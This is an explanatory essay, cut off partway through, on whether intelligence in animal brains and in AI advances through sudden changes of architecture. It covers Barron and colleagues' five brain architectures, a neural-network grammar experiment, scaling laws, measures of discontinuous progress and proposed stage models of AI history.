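# Does Intelligence Advance by Sudden Changes of Architecture? Evidence from Evolution and AI

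## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some biologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers hold that intelligence advances mainly through a small number of changes in how a system is organised. On this view, brains and machines still grow and learn between those changes, but their organisation limits how far they can improve. The strongest version of the claim adds that the changes are abrupt, that they occur in both brains and AI, and that the pattern can therefore help to forecast AI. This matters to people who plan for advanced AI because a sudden advance would leave them less time to test new systems and react to them.

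The claim combines four statements that need separate evidence:

1. Natural intelligence developed through transitions, meaning changes of organisation that altered what a lineage could later become.
2. AI also developed through transitions.
3. A common cause explains both histories.
4. The pattern supports forecasts of AI.

Most writers defend only some of these. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that animal nervous systems went through five transitions, and they say little about AI. Science in Public's press release for the paper, *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, adds that AI is still a long way from joining the list. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes discontinuous and irreversible shifts in AI in 1956, 1986, 2012 and 2017. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial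 intelligence architectures*, proposes that blind mutation and deliberate design leave similar statistical traces because the range of workable designs has a similar shape in biology and in engineering.

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment*, come closest to making a forecast. They match five stages of AI to cuneiform, the alphabet, grammar and logic, calculus, and formal logical systems, and they present the last two stages as still ahead. They compare AI with the history of writing and mathematics, so even a perfect match would not show that AI develops as brains did.

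A forecast from brains to AI depends heavily on the two histories having a common cause. If they are alike only by coincidence, the pace of brain evolution is no evidence about the next AI system. A forecaster would then have to rely on AI's own record, or on the record of technology in general, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examines.

### Architecture

An architecture is the basic organisation of an information-processing system: its operations, representations, memory and routes of information flow. Barron and colleagues define the term in much this way, with most emphasis on memory and routes. *Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) gives a compatible definition from computing, in which an architecture is a fixed framework that allows a range of variations, as a building allows different furniture. The architecture stays the same while a computer's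 programs and data change, or a mind's knowledge and skills.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly have brains with different architectures. In the worm, information runs mostly one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In the fly, it circulates through loops that connect the main regions of the brain. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that the worm has some loops too, so the classification depends on the overall flow. A worm with ten times as many neurons in the same layout would have a larger brain but the same architecture. A honeybee that learns its way around in a few short flights also keeps the same architecture, because it has only added knowledge to the brain it already had.

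Artificial neural networks vary along the same lines. They consist of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the numbers (parameters) that set how strongly each unit responds to its inputs. In a feed-forward network, information passes from input to output without loops, so nothing carries over from one input to the next. In a recurrent network, later processing feeds back into earlier processing. A recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word keeps a running summary, or state, and updates it at each word. The state serves as a form of memory, but it has a fixed size and has to hold more as the text grows.

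The transformer, introduced in 2017, lets each element of a sequence draw directly on the others through a mechanism called attention. For every token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. A model that predicts text applies this only to tokens that have already appeared. As Fang and colleagues note, a computer can do the calculation for all tokens at once, which suits modern graphics processors and allowed models to become very large. The drawback is that a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

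Language models moved from recurrent networks to transformers, which have no internal loops. A transformer still loops in a sense when it generates text, because each new token becomes part of the next input. Barron and colleagues describe brains as evolving in the opposite order, from feed-forward to recurrent.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) isolated the effect of architecture by comparing language models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. It used 72 models, 36 with 340 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, and 36 with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Within each group, the models differed in how they handled attention. Some layers used full attention, as in the original transformer, and others used linear attention, which needs less computation because it summarises the earlier text in a state of fixed size.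 General language modelling hardly changed with the mix of layers, but recall improved significantly as the share of full-attention layers rose, especially once there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one.

The boundaries between these types are not sharp. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a layer of linear attention is equivalent to a recurrent layer with a larger state. Recent models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear combine linear and full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its layers and training it further. If architecture can change a few layers at a time, the number of transitions in AI's history depends partly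 on what the historian counts as a new architecture.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Researchers often relate it to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats falling loss as key to understanding the advance of AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first phase of training. But it points out that loss does not account for the second phase, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

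A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of compute, model size or data. A simple version for compute is

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are numbers fitted to experiments. Suppose that two architectures have the same E and the same b. The better one then saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it has a larger b, its advantage grows as the models grow.

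*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so a small experiment would have understated what the transformer made possible. Later refinements to the transformer seem to have saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

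### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

Much of the disagreement about sudden progress comes from using one word for three things. A jump is a sudden rise in a measured ability, well above its earlier trend. A speed-up is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A change in potential affects what selection, training or scale can achieve later, even if nothing improves immediately.

A hypothetical measure starts at 100 in year 0 and rises by 10 points a year, and the existing design can never take it above 250. After year 5, one of three changes occurs. A jump adds a one-off 50 points to the usual 10, equal to five years of progress. A speed-up doubles the yearly gain to 20. The third change raises the ceiling from 250 to 500 but has no visible effect at the time.

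| Year | No change | Jump | Speed-up | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 210 | 170 | 160 |
| 10 | 200 | 250 | 250 | 200 |
| 15 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 20 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 300 |

By year 10 the jump and the speed-up have led to the same score, and an observer with only the figures for years 5 and 10 could not tell them apart. By year 15 all four columns show the same score. The change in potential shows up last, and it is the only one of the three changes that takes the score to a level the old design could not have reached.

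AI Impacts measures jumps this way, by how many years early a result arrived. It ignores anything under ten years, so the invented jump would not have counted. Real cases can combine the senses. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by about 140 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before.

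Barron and colleagues use "transition" for a change in potential. They write that major transitions "do not need to be sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic", and they suggest that a new brain architecture may at first have only done the old tasks more efficiently. The transition changed the lineage's evolvability, the range of traits it could realistically evolve from there. Their theory is not evidence for jumps, but a reader could easily take it that way after seeing only the headline of their popular article in The Conversation, *All animal intelligence was shaped by just 5 leaps in brain evolution*.

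The same distinction matters in a recent dispute about AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published for its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, which looks like a speed-up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the gains from the delayed research all at once. If so, the bend in the trend is closer to a jump that makes up for the delay. Less than a year of data after the bend is too little to tell which explanation is right, for the reason shown in the table.

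### Timescales and measures

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the timescale. Science in Public puts brain evolution at a billion years. A reorganisation that took a million years would occupy a thousandth of that time and might look instantaneous in the fossil record, but it would have lasted 50,000 generations in an animal with a twenty-year generation. A decade-long change is far too brief for a palaeontologist to detect, but it would span most of an AI engineer's career. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of world economic output over the past ten thousand years. The figures fit a single accelerating curve, so growth seems continuous, but on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden.

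The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. From the same data, AI Impacts calculates that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had itself been accelerating. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally assumes linear or exponential progress, which makes jumps easier to find in a trend that was already bending upwards.

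Whether an advance looks sudden also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons brought about seven thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness. Test scores can make a smooth improvement look sudden. If a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60%. Economic output tends to make sudden improvements look gradual, since firms take time to adopt what a new system can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

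How fast AI advances is a separate question from how smoothly it advances. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth". A smooth advance towards very powerful AI could take less calendar time than one with a late jump, because each improved system would help build the next.

### What a robust pattern would require

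People can easily find stages in any history once they know how it turned out, so the pattern of transitions is robust only if the cases are independent. The five brain architectures are not independent, because each builds on earlier ones, according to Barron and colleagues. Separate lineages that arrived at similar architectures would be better evidence. AI has few separate lineages. Spiro counts about 20 major research groups, and they read one another's papers and reuse one another's code.

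Researchers also need to fix the boundaries between stages before they look at the outcome. The existing lists for AI suggest that they have not done this. Fang and colleagues treat everything before 2017 as one stage, while *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* finds three transitions in the same period. Two of those three are not changes of architecture. The 1956 entry is a conference, and the 1986 entry is the revival of backpropagation, a training method. AI Impacts is more careful. It says that it picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, and so treats its results as an upper limit on how common jumps are.

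The claim also requires a shared mechanism, which similar-looking curves do not establish. Spiro gathered 935 experiments in which AI researchers removed or altered part of a model, and found that the effects had a distribution much like that of mutations in living things. But Spiro had to reconstruct much of the biological data from published summaries, and concedes that the match might arise only because both kinds of system have many parts. Another possible shared mechanism is pressure to save resources. Barron and colleagues think that pressure to save energy and materials drove the brain transitions, and the need to save computing resources led engineers to linear attention. The parallel is suggestive, but saving resources is a motive for nearly all engineering, most of which produces no transition.

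Finally, the pattern should hold in cases that were not used to find it. For example, a rule drawn from vertebrate brains could be tested on the octopus, and one drawn from AI up to 2016 should have given some idea of what the transformer would change. Without such a test, a theory that fits all past transitions may only describe them.

### The main positions

The debate about AI has centred on human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that humans differ so much from chimpanzees, despite having such similar DNA, that general intelligence may have a threshold beyond which ability rises steeply. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects investment in AI and its abilities to grow without huge jumps, so that AI will have changed the world a great deal before it matches people in all areas. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*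 summarises their 2021 debate. Critics of the evolutionary argument reply that natural selection favoured intelligence only indirectly and intermittently, whereas AI developers pursue useful ability constantly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but calls the question open.

A change in potential need not produce a jump, so Barron and colleagues could be right about brains whichever side is right about AI. The remaining disagreements are largely about evidence: whether the human mind arose suddenly, whether other lineages repeated the pattern, and whether new architectures have pushed AI above its earlier trend. People who agree on all of that can still disagree about how well past transitions can be used to predict the date or size of the next one.

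## The case from animal brains

### Major transitions in the history of life

The biological case for transitions in intelligence begins with a theory about life in general. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that a few changes in the organisation of living things, and in how they pass on information, altered what could evolve afterwards. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, lists the eight changes they proposed:

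1. from replicating molecules to protocells, the forerunners of cells
2. from separate genes to chromosomes
3. from RNA to DNA as the genetic material
4. from prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) to eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus)
5. from asexual clones to sexual populations
6. from single cells to multicellular organisms
7. from solitary individuals to colonies
8. from primate societies to human societies with language

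A transition of this kind can start with a modest benefit. Genes on the same chromosome replicate together, which reduces conflict between them and keeps useful combinations in the same offspring. Natural selection could have favoured chromosomes for those reasons alone. Organisms with chromosomes could later evolve networks of genes, and Barron and colleagues point out that simple replicating molecules could not.

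Transitions are also hard to undo. The ancestor of the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies its energy, once lived on its own. After it became part of another cell, most of its genes moved to the host's nucleus, so it was very unlikely to live independently again.

Critics object that the eight items do not belong together. In some, units that used to reproduce separately can now reproduce only as part of a larger whole, as the cells of an animal do. DNA, sex and language created no such larger individual and qualify only because they changed how information passes between generations. The philosopher Samir Okasha and others would drop them. Szathmáry replied in 2015 that the two kinds of change are linked in practice, since new ways of passing on information often had to come before new individuals could form.

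This dispute applies to brains because a new kind of brain does not create a new kind of individual either. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry left the nervous system off their list, but *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) reports that, before Maynard Smith died, they had considered adding it.

### Lists based on abilities

Most attempts to extend the theory to minds have listed new abilities. The best known is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test". *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) traces it to two of Dennett's books from the 1990s. The tower has four levels. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can imagine an action and reject it if they expect it to end badly. Gregorian creatures use social tools, above all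 language. Faced with an unfamiliar berry, a Skinnerian creature has to taste it, a Popperian one may work out that it is risky, and a Gregorian one can ask others whether it is safe.

The tower describes four kinds of mind without explaining how one could have evolved into the next. In reply to a critic, Dennett (2019) admitted that he had "skimped" on the steps from Skinnerian to Popperian to Gregorian creatures, and he sketched an explanation.

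Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, base their list of transitions on learning. In their account, the first nervous systems improved habituation and sensitisation, in which an animal responds less or more strongly to a stimulus it has met before. Animals with a central nervous system could then form simple associations. Next came unlimited associative learning, their term for the ability to learn about combinations of stimuli from several senses and to connect events separated by a gap in time. Imagination and symbolic culture came last. They think that unlimited associative learning evolved gradually, mostly during the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution that began about 540 million years ago. They also accept that every transition has grey areas around it.

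Barron and colleagues agree that these abilities matter but doubt that abilities are the right things to list. Abilities overlap, and there is no agreement on which are basic and which derive from others. The lists also tend to favour whatever seems special about humans. Their main objection is a dilemma. If a new ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need to speak of a major transition. If its main benefits came to distant descendants, those benefits cannot explain why it appeared, because natural selection does not act on future benefits. Language is an awkward case because it is very useful once everyone has it but much less useful to the first speaker.

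They avoid the dilemma by separating why a transition happens from why it matters. A change of architecture can spread because it saves resources immediately, and turn out to matter because of what it later allows to evolve.

Klein (2021), in *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, argues that limited resources help explain why brains became more complicated. Mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate a very wide range of functions, given enough units. If a simple design can in principle compute the same things as a complicated one, greater ability alone cannot explain the added complexity. But brains have limited time, space and energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses 20% of its daily energy, so a layout that does the same job with fewer resources is an advantage.

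### Five architectures

Barron and colleagues identify at least five transitions, each of which produced a different architecture.

The hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a decentralised architecture. It has no brain, only a diffuse net of nerve cells in which information passes locally between cells that sense and cells that act. Before there were nerves, signals had to spread through the body as chemicals, which is slow and imprecise in a large animal. Faster coordination could therefore have been enough of an advantage for the first nerve nets to evolve. Once a basic net existed, evolution could divide it into specialised ones. The hydra now has three non-overlapping nets: one makes its body narrower, one pulls it into a ball and one stretches it in response to light. Much of the machinery in nerve cells, including the channels that carry electrical signals, is older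 than nervous systems, so the first nervous systems were largely a new arrangement of existing parts.

A flatworm has a centralised architecture. Its main sense organs sit in its head, close to a simple brain, and commands travel from the brain along parallel nerve cords to the rest of the body. Information flows mostly one way. A central hub reduces the number of connections needed. Linking ten organs directly to one another takes 45 connections, while linking them through a hub takes ten. Adding an eleventh organ takes ten more connections without a hub, but only one with it. Centralisation made complex bodies with limbs possible, along with new kinds of learning that combine the senses. Worms can learn to respond to a stimulus in one context and not another, and can recall through one sense what they learned through another.

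Insects have a recurrent architecture, in which information circulates through loops between sensory and motor regions. Loops save tissue because a ten-stage calculation needs ten layers in a feed-forward network, whereas a recurrent network may be able to use one layer ten times. Recurrence should therefore spread when running the loop takes less energy than growing and maintaining extra layers.

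Loops allowed new abilities to evolve, a benefit that goes well beyond the saving. Activity that keeps circulating in a loop can act as working memory, so an insect can learn that one event predicts another some time later. Loops also help an insect allow for its own movements. When it turns, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and its brain can cancel out this motion by sending a copy of the motor command back to the visual system.

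Birds and other vertebrates have a laminated architecture, in which several recurrent systems work in parallel and interact. Despite the name, the systems need not form visible layers. The mammalian cortex has them, but the equivalent part of a bird's brain consists of clusters of cells. In vertebrates, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia help to choose a goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach it. With practice, control of a movement shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum. Barron and colleagues also classify octopuses and their relatives as laminated.

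Lamination saves resources because several processes can share one representation, although they interfere with each other if they need it at the same time. Learning can reduce this interference by sending the processes along different routes. Parallel routes also make further evolution easier, because if two pathways contribute to the same job, one can take on a new role while the other keeps the old function. Barron and colleagues connect lamination with longer sequences of behaviour and with predictions over several timescales.

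Barron and colleagues describe the human brain as having a reflective architecture, meaning that it can represent its own flow of control and change it. They take the term from computing, where a reflective program can read and alter its own code. A cook can follow a new recipe through a long series of steps in an order never tried before, and later reorganise them to save time. Reflection lets people learn both the solution to a problem and a better way of solving it. It also supports language, which people can use to pass instructions to each other and divide a task among many. Barron and colleagues do not say whether reflection came before or after language.

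The efficiency explanation is much more complete for the first three architectures than for the last two. A nerve net is faster than diffusion, a hub needs fewer links, and a loop needs fewer neurons. An early, crude version of each could have helped an animal even without giving it new abilities. Barron and colleagues list several efficiencies of lamination and reflection but do not similarly work through what a first step toward either would have required. A reader could therefore accept their account of the insect brain but find their account of the human brain incomplete.

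### Greater potential without a jump

A transition can begin simply as a way to save energy, so it need not be sudden or dramatic. Suppose two populations of worm-like animals have the same behavior and abilities, but one has begun to reuse its neurons in loops because this saves energy. Their descendants might still differ enormously, because working memory can evolve far more easily in the lineage with loops. The theory therefore supports a change in evolutionary potential, but doesn't specify how long that potential goes unused.

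New forms of learning also affect later evolution by helping populations keep their genetic variety. When conditions change, a population that cannot learn may survive only through the few individuals that happen to have the right genes, and the rest of its variety disappears. Learning gives a population a better chance of adjusting without this loss, so natural selection has more variety to act on when conditions change again.

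Barron and colleagues call the transitions "cumulative but not progressive". They are cumulative because recurrence, for example, is useful mainly in a brain that already has a centre. They are not progressive because every architecture has drawbacks. A central brain integrates information well, but it is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. Recurrent networks need more training before they become useful. A small animal that lives for a few weeks may gain nothing from greater flexibility. Animals with simple nervous systems vastly outnumber those with complex ones.

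A lineage is nevertheless unlikely to return to its old architecture once its members have come to depend on abilities that the old architecture cannot easily support. This is a weaker kind of irreversibility than that of the mitochondrion, which can no longer reproduce independently.

### Transitions in life and in cognition

Saberi mainly argues that major transitions in life and major transitions in cognition are separate categories, even though both widen what can evolve. Saberi wants each category to be a natural kind, a group whose members share properties that tend to occur together, so that knowing about one member helps to predict others. Transitions in life all create a new individual from smaller ones, with cooperation and a division of labour among the parts. Transitions in cognition reorganise the nervous system, increase energy efficiency and add new types of learning. On this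 view, language is only a transition in cognition.

If Saberi is right, the theory's success with chromosomes and colonies is not evidence for transitions in brains, and the list for brains needs its own definition and explanation. Saberi thinks that Barron and colleagues and Ginsburg and Jablonka both provide these, and that their lists roughly match step by step. Barron and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison, saying there is "no easy mapping" between their list and earlier ones because a type of learning and an architecture are different things. Even a close match would be limited confirmation, since both teams started from the same well-known differences between animals.

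The two accounts differ most over causes. Barron and colleagues argue that brain structure changes first and new learning follows. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that learning can come first. An animal whose brain develops flexibly tries out solutions to a problem and keeps those that work, and later genetic changes make the helpful brain structure develop more reliably. Saberi warns that this account risks explaining a structure by benefits that arrived long afterwards. He adds that the risk depends on how soon primitive forms of the new learning appeared, which is an empirical question.

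Saberi also notes that Barron and colleagues say little about how brains develop or the environments in which animals live, though both affect what counts as efficient. A loop that saves energy for an insect tracking moving prey might waste energy in an animal that stays in one place. Saberi concludes that the two explanations are complementary and may contribute in different proportions to each transition.

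Nejad Kourki adds a "transition zero" before the first nerve net. Before neurons evolved, unspecialised cells in early animals coordinated their behaviour collectively, for instance through sheets of tissue that could contract. Specialised neurons came next, and then nervous tissues and organs, which correspond to the decentralised and centralised architectures. Barron and colleagues never presented their list as complete, so the addition does not contradict it. But it does mean that the number of transitions depends partly on where a researcher begins and how finely they divide the stages.

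The most basic objection is that the whole sequence is speculative. Barron and colleagues accept this, writing that brains do not fossilise and the evolutionary record has gaps, so nobody can follow a lineage from one architecture to the next in detail. They reply that they are offering "how possibly" explanations, which describe a route that natural selection could have taken and suggest hypotheses to test. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the transitions would have required foresight, but it does not establish that evolution took this route rather than another plausible one.

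### Grammars as a measure of architecture

Computer science offers one way to make the theory more precise. An automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it according to a set of rules called a grammar. Automata form a hierarchy because some grammars need machines with better memory than others. *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (Klein and Barron, 2024) uses this hierarchy to compare types of brain.

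The finite-state automaton, at the bottom, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can check the pattern ABABAB because it needs to remember only the last letter, but it cannot handle the grammar AⁿBⁿ, in which any number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. For example, AABB is correct and AAB is not. A machine with 100 states has to reuse a state if it reads enough As, and it then cannot distinguish some strings of different lengths.

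A pushdown automaton solves the problem with a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates. It adds a plate for each A, removes one for each B, and accepts the string if the pile is empty at the end. Grammars that need this kind of memory are called context-free. Some context-sensitive grammars, such as AⁿBⁿCⁿ, need a more flexible memory. The most general machine is the Turing machine, which has unlimited memory that it can read and rewrite in any order.

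*Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, an essay on a neuroscience blog, summarises how Klein and Barron apply this to brains. Central brains process information faster and with better coordination than nerve nets, but their formal class is no higher. Recurrence adds memory over time, lamination adds hierarchical processing, and reflection lets a system monitor itself.

Architectures correspond only loosely to levels of the hierarchy. According to the same essay, recurrent networks are enough for the grammars that finite-state machines can handle, but the next level needs something like a stack, and it is uncertain where the brain might keep one. One proposal is the hippocampus, a region involved in memory that can replay recent activity forwards or backwards. Every real brain also has limited memory, and people lose track of sentences with more than about three nested clauses, so the hierarchy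 is best understood as comparing how designs would behave if their memory could grow.

Rogers and Pullum (2011) argued in *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy* that experiments comparing humans with other animals had focused too much on the boundary between finite-state and context-free grammars. They recommended finer distinctions within the finite-state level as a better guide to differences between species.

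### A test with artificial networks

Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) tested part of the theory in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition with Artificial Neural Networks*. The team, which included all three proponents of the five architectures, built 800 small networks to represent three of those architectures. They wanted to see whether changing the flow of information, while holding size and resources constant, would affect what the networks could learn.

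The task was to tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The researchers used seven types of grammar, five within the finite-state level and two above it. For each grammar they generated 500 correct and 500 incorrect strings, all 12 letters long, from a six-letter alphabet. They trained each network on most of the strings and tested it on the rest. The networks had up to three hidden layers and between 32 and 512 neurons.

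Feed-forward networks received the whole string at once. Recurrent networks read it through a sliding window that ranged from one letter to all 12. Some recurrent networks were plain, while others had gated recurrent units, which learn how much of the earlier state to keep and are easier to train. The table shows the estimated percentage of test strings that each type classified correctly, adjusted for size, depth and other differences.

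| Grammar type | What the rules govern | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | Which short sequences may appear | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 |
| Locally testable | Which short sequences must appear | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 |
| Threshold testable | How often they may appear | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 |
| Threshold with order | The order in which they appear | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 |
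| Monadic second-order | Repetition in multiples of a number | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 |
| Context-free | Matching halves, including AⁿBⁿ | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 |
| Context-sensitive | Matching thirds (AⁿBⁿCⁿ) | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 |

Gated networks did best on every grammar, and the differences were statistically significant. Their lead over feed-forward networks was largest on the most complex grammars, as expected from the theory. On the context-sensitive strings, gated networks scored 96.50% and feed-forward networks scored 92.77%.

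Voudouris and colleagues describe the improvement on complex grammars as "qualitative", which is too strong a word for the figures. The lead of 3.73 points matters, since it cuts the error rate from about 7.2% to 3.5%, but a feed-forward network that gets almost 93% right is not facing a task beyond its architecture. The essay that summarises Klein and Barron also overstates the result when it says that the gap "widens sharply" higher up the hierarchy. The lead starts at 1.32 points, falls to 0.66 and then rises to 3.73.

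"Qualitative" more accurately describes the difference in input. Unlike the kind of feed-forward network used here, a recurrent network can read a string a few letters at a time. This difference follows from the networks' design, so no experiment was needed to show it. Voudouris and colleagues note that a recurrent network has no advantage when it receives the whole string at once.

The fixed length of the strings is a more serious problem. AⁿBⁿ is beyond a finite-state machine only because *n* can grow without limit. The number of possible 12-letter strings is finite, so a large enough finite-state machine can handle them all. The experiment also allowed a simple shortcut. In its version of AⁿBⁿ, the first letter had to form a permitted pair with the seventh, the second with the eighth, and so on. A network with a seven-letter window could see both members of a pair at once, so it needed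 no stack. Recurrent networks did best with a window of seven letters on the context-free grammars and five on the context-sensitive ones, the sizes that the shortcut requires. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is a valid finite-state strategy.

The scores do not follow the hierarchy closely either. Every type of network scored lowest on the monadic second-order grammars, even though these rank below the context-free and context-sensitive ones. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that 12 letters may be too few to reveal a repeating cycle.

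The plain recurrent networks complicate the result further. They did worse than feed-forward networks on five of the seven grammar types and were less than half a point ahead on the other two. Loops alone mostly reduced accuracy, and the benefit appeared only with gates, which made the loops easier to train. Voudouris and colleagues compare the difficulty of training to the barrier that makes biological transitions rare. The analogy is reasonable for the difficulty of making a transition, but it does not show that a transition would be hard to reverse.

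Lamination brought no overall benefit. Feed-forward networks did better by 0.08 points with it, but plain recurrent networks did worse by 0.86 points and gated ones by 0.07. Across all networks, it reduced accuracy by 0.36 to 0.54 points on the three most complex types of grammar. Voudouris and colleagues infer that extra structure is not enough without some way to coordinate it, and suggest that lamination might help with other tasks, such as learning a song or making a simple tool. Their version of lamination was also a poor match for a vertebrate brain, because they split the hidden layers into separate channels that joined only at the end, whereas the vertebrate systems interact throughout. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the fourth transition, but it leaves that transition without experimental support.

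A stricter test would train networks on short strings and then give them much longer ones, so that memorising local pairs would no longer work. Voudouris and colleagues did not run such a test. The essay reports that every architecture tried on its author's own benchmark failed to generalise systematically, even on finite-state grammars.

Testing the central claim about evolvability would require a different experiment, because none of the 800 networks evolved. Researchers could let populations of networks reproduce and mutate, with a fitness penalty for each neuron and processing step. If the theory is right, loops should spread first because they add little to this penalty, and the populations that have them should later evolve abilities that the others rarely do.

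## The case that AI has developed in the same way

The theory of five brain architectures concerns only animals. Extending it to machines requires separate evidence that AI has developed in a similar way. Three recent papers look for such evidence in, respectively, the history of writing, the dates of famous AI systems, and experiments that take AI models apart.

### From cuneiform to formal logic

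Fang and colleagues argue that AI is passing through the same stages as the tools people have used to record and check their thoughts.

| Human invention | AI counterpart | Period in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cuneiform | Expert systems, built from hand-written rules | Before 2017 |
| The alphabet | The transformer | 2017 to 2023 |
| Grammar and logic | Methods that make a model set out or criticise its own reasoning | The present |
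| Calculus | Neural networks combined with symbolic systems, and reasoning written as programs | Next |
| Formal logical systems | AI with provably safe behaviour | The final goal |

Cuneiform scribes spent years learning a large stock of signs, which they used mainly for accounts and laws. Expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, similarly depended on facts and rules that engineers had gathered from specialists. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. These systems failed badly on cases their rules did not cover. The alphabet replaced thousands of signs with a few letters that could spell any word. Fang and colleagues compare the transformer's tokens to those letters, because one design can handle sentences, images or proteins. But the numbers inside a transformer are much harder for people to read than an expert system's rules.

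The third stage includes chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, and Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. It also includes ReAct, a loop in which a model writes down a thought, uses a tool and reads the result.

The mapping has no stage for the thirty years after expert systems began to decline in the late 1980s, even though those years include the rise of modern neural networks. Fang and colleagues also call the sequence "necessary, if not inevitable", but then suggest that future models might build concepts out of meaningful components, as Chinese characters do. If a writing system that never became an alphabet can be a model for better AI, the alphabet was not a necessary stage.

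The larger problem is that the comparison is with cultural tools, not brains. A Sumerian scribe and Isaac Newton had the same kind of brain, and calculus changed what people could do with that brain without changing its architecture. The third AI stage is similar, since chain of thought, Constitutional AI and ReAct all work with an ordinary transformer.

### The forecast of a neuro-symbolic stage

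The fourth stage is a forecast, and there is now some evidence to test it against. Fang and colleagues expect reasoning in ordinary language to reach a limit because small errors build up. A chain of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. They propose a neuro-symbolic system, in which a neural network suggests ideas and a symbolic program checks each step by formal rules. Their main example is AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for solving olympiad geometry problems. Its language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, a deduction engine works out everything that follows, and the two repeat this until they reach a proof.

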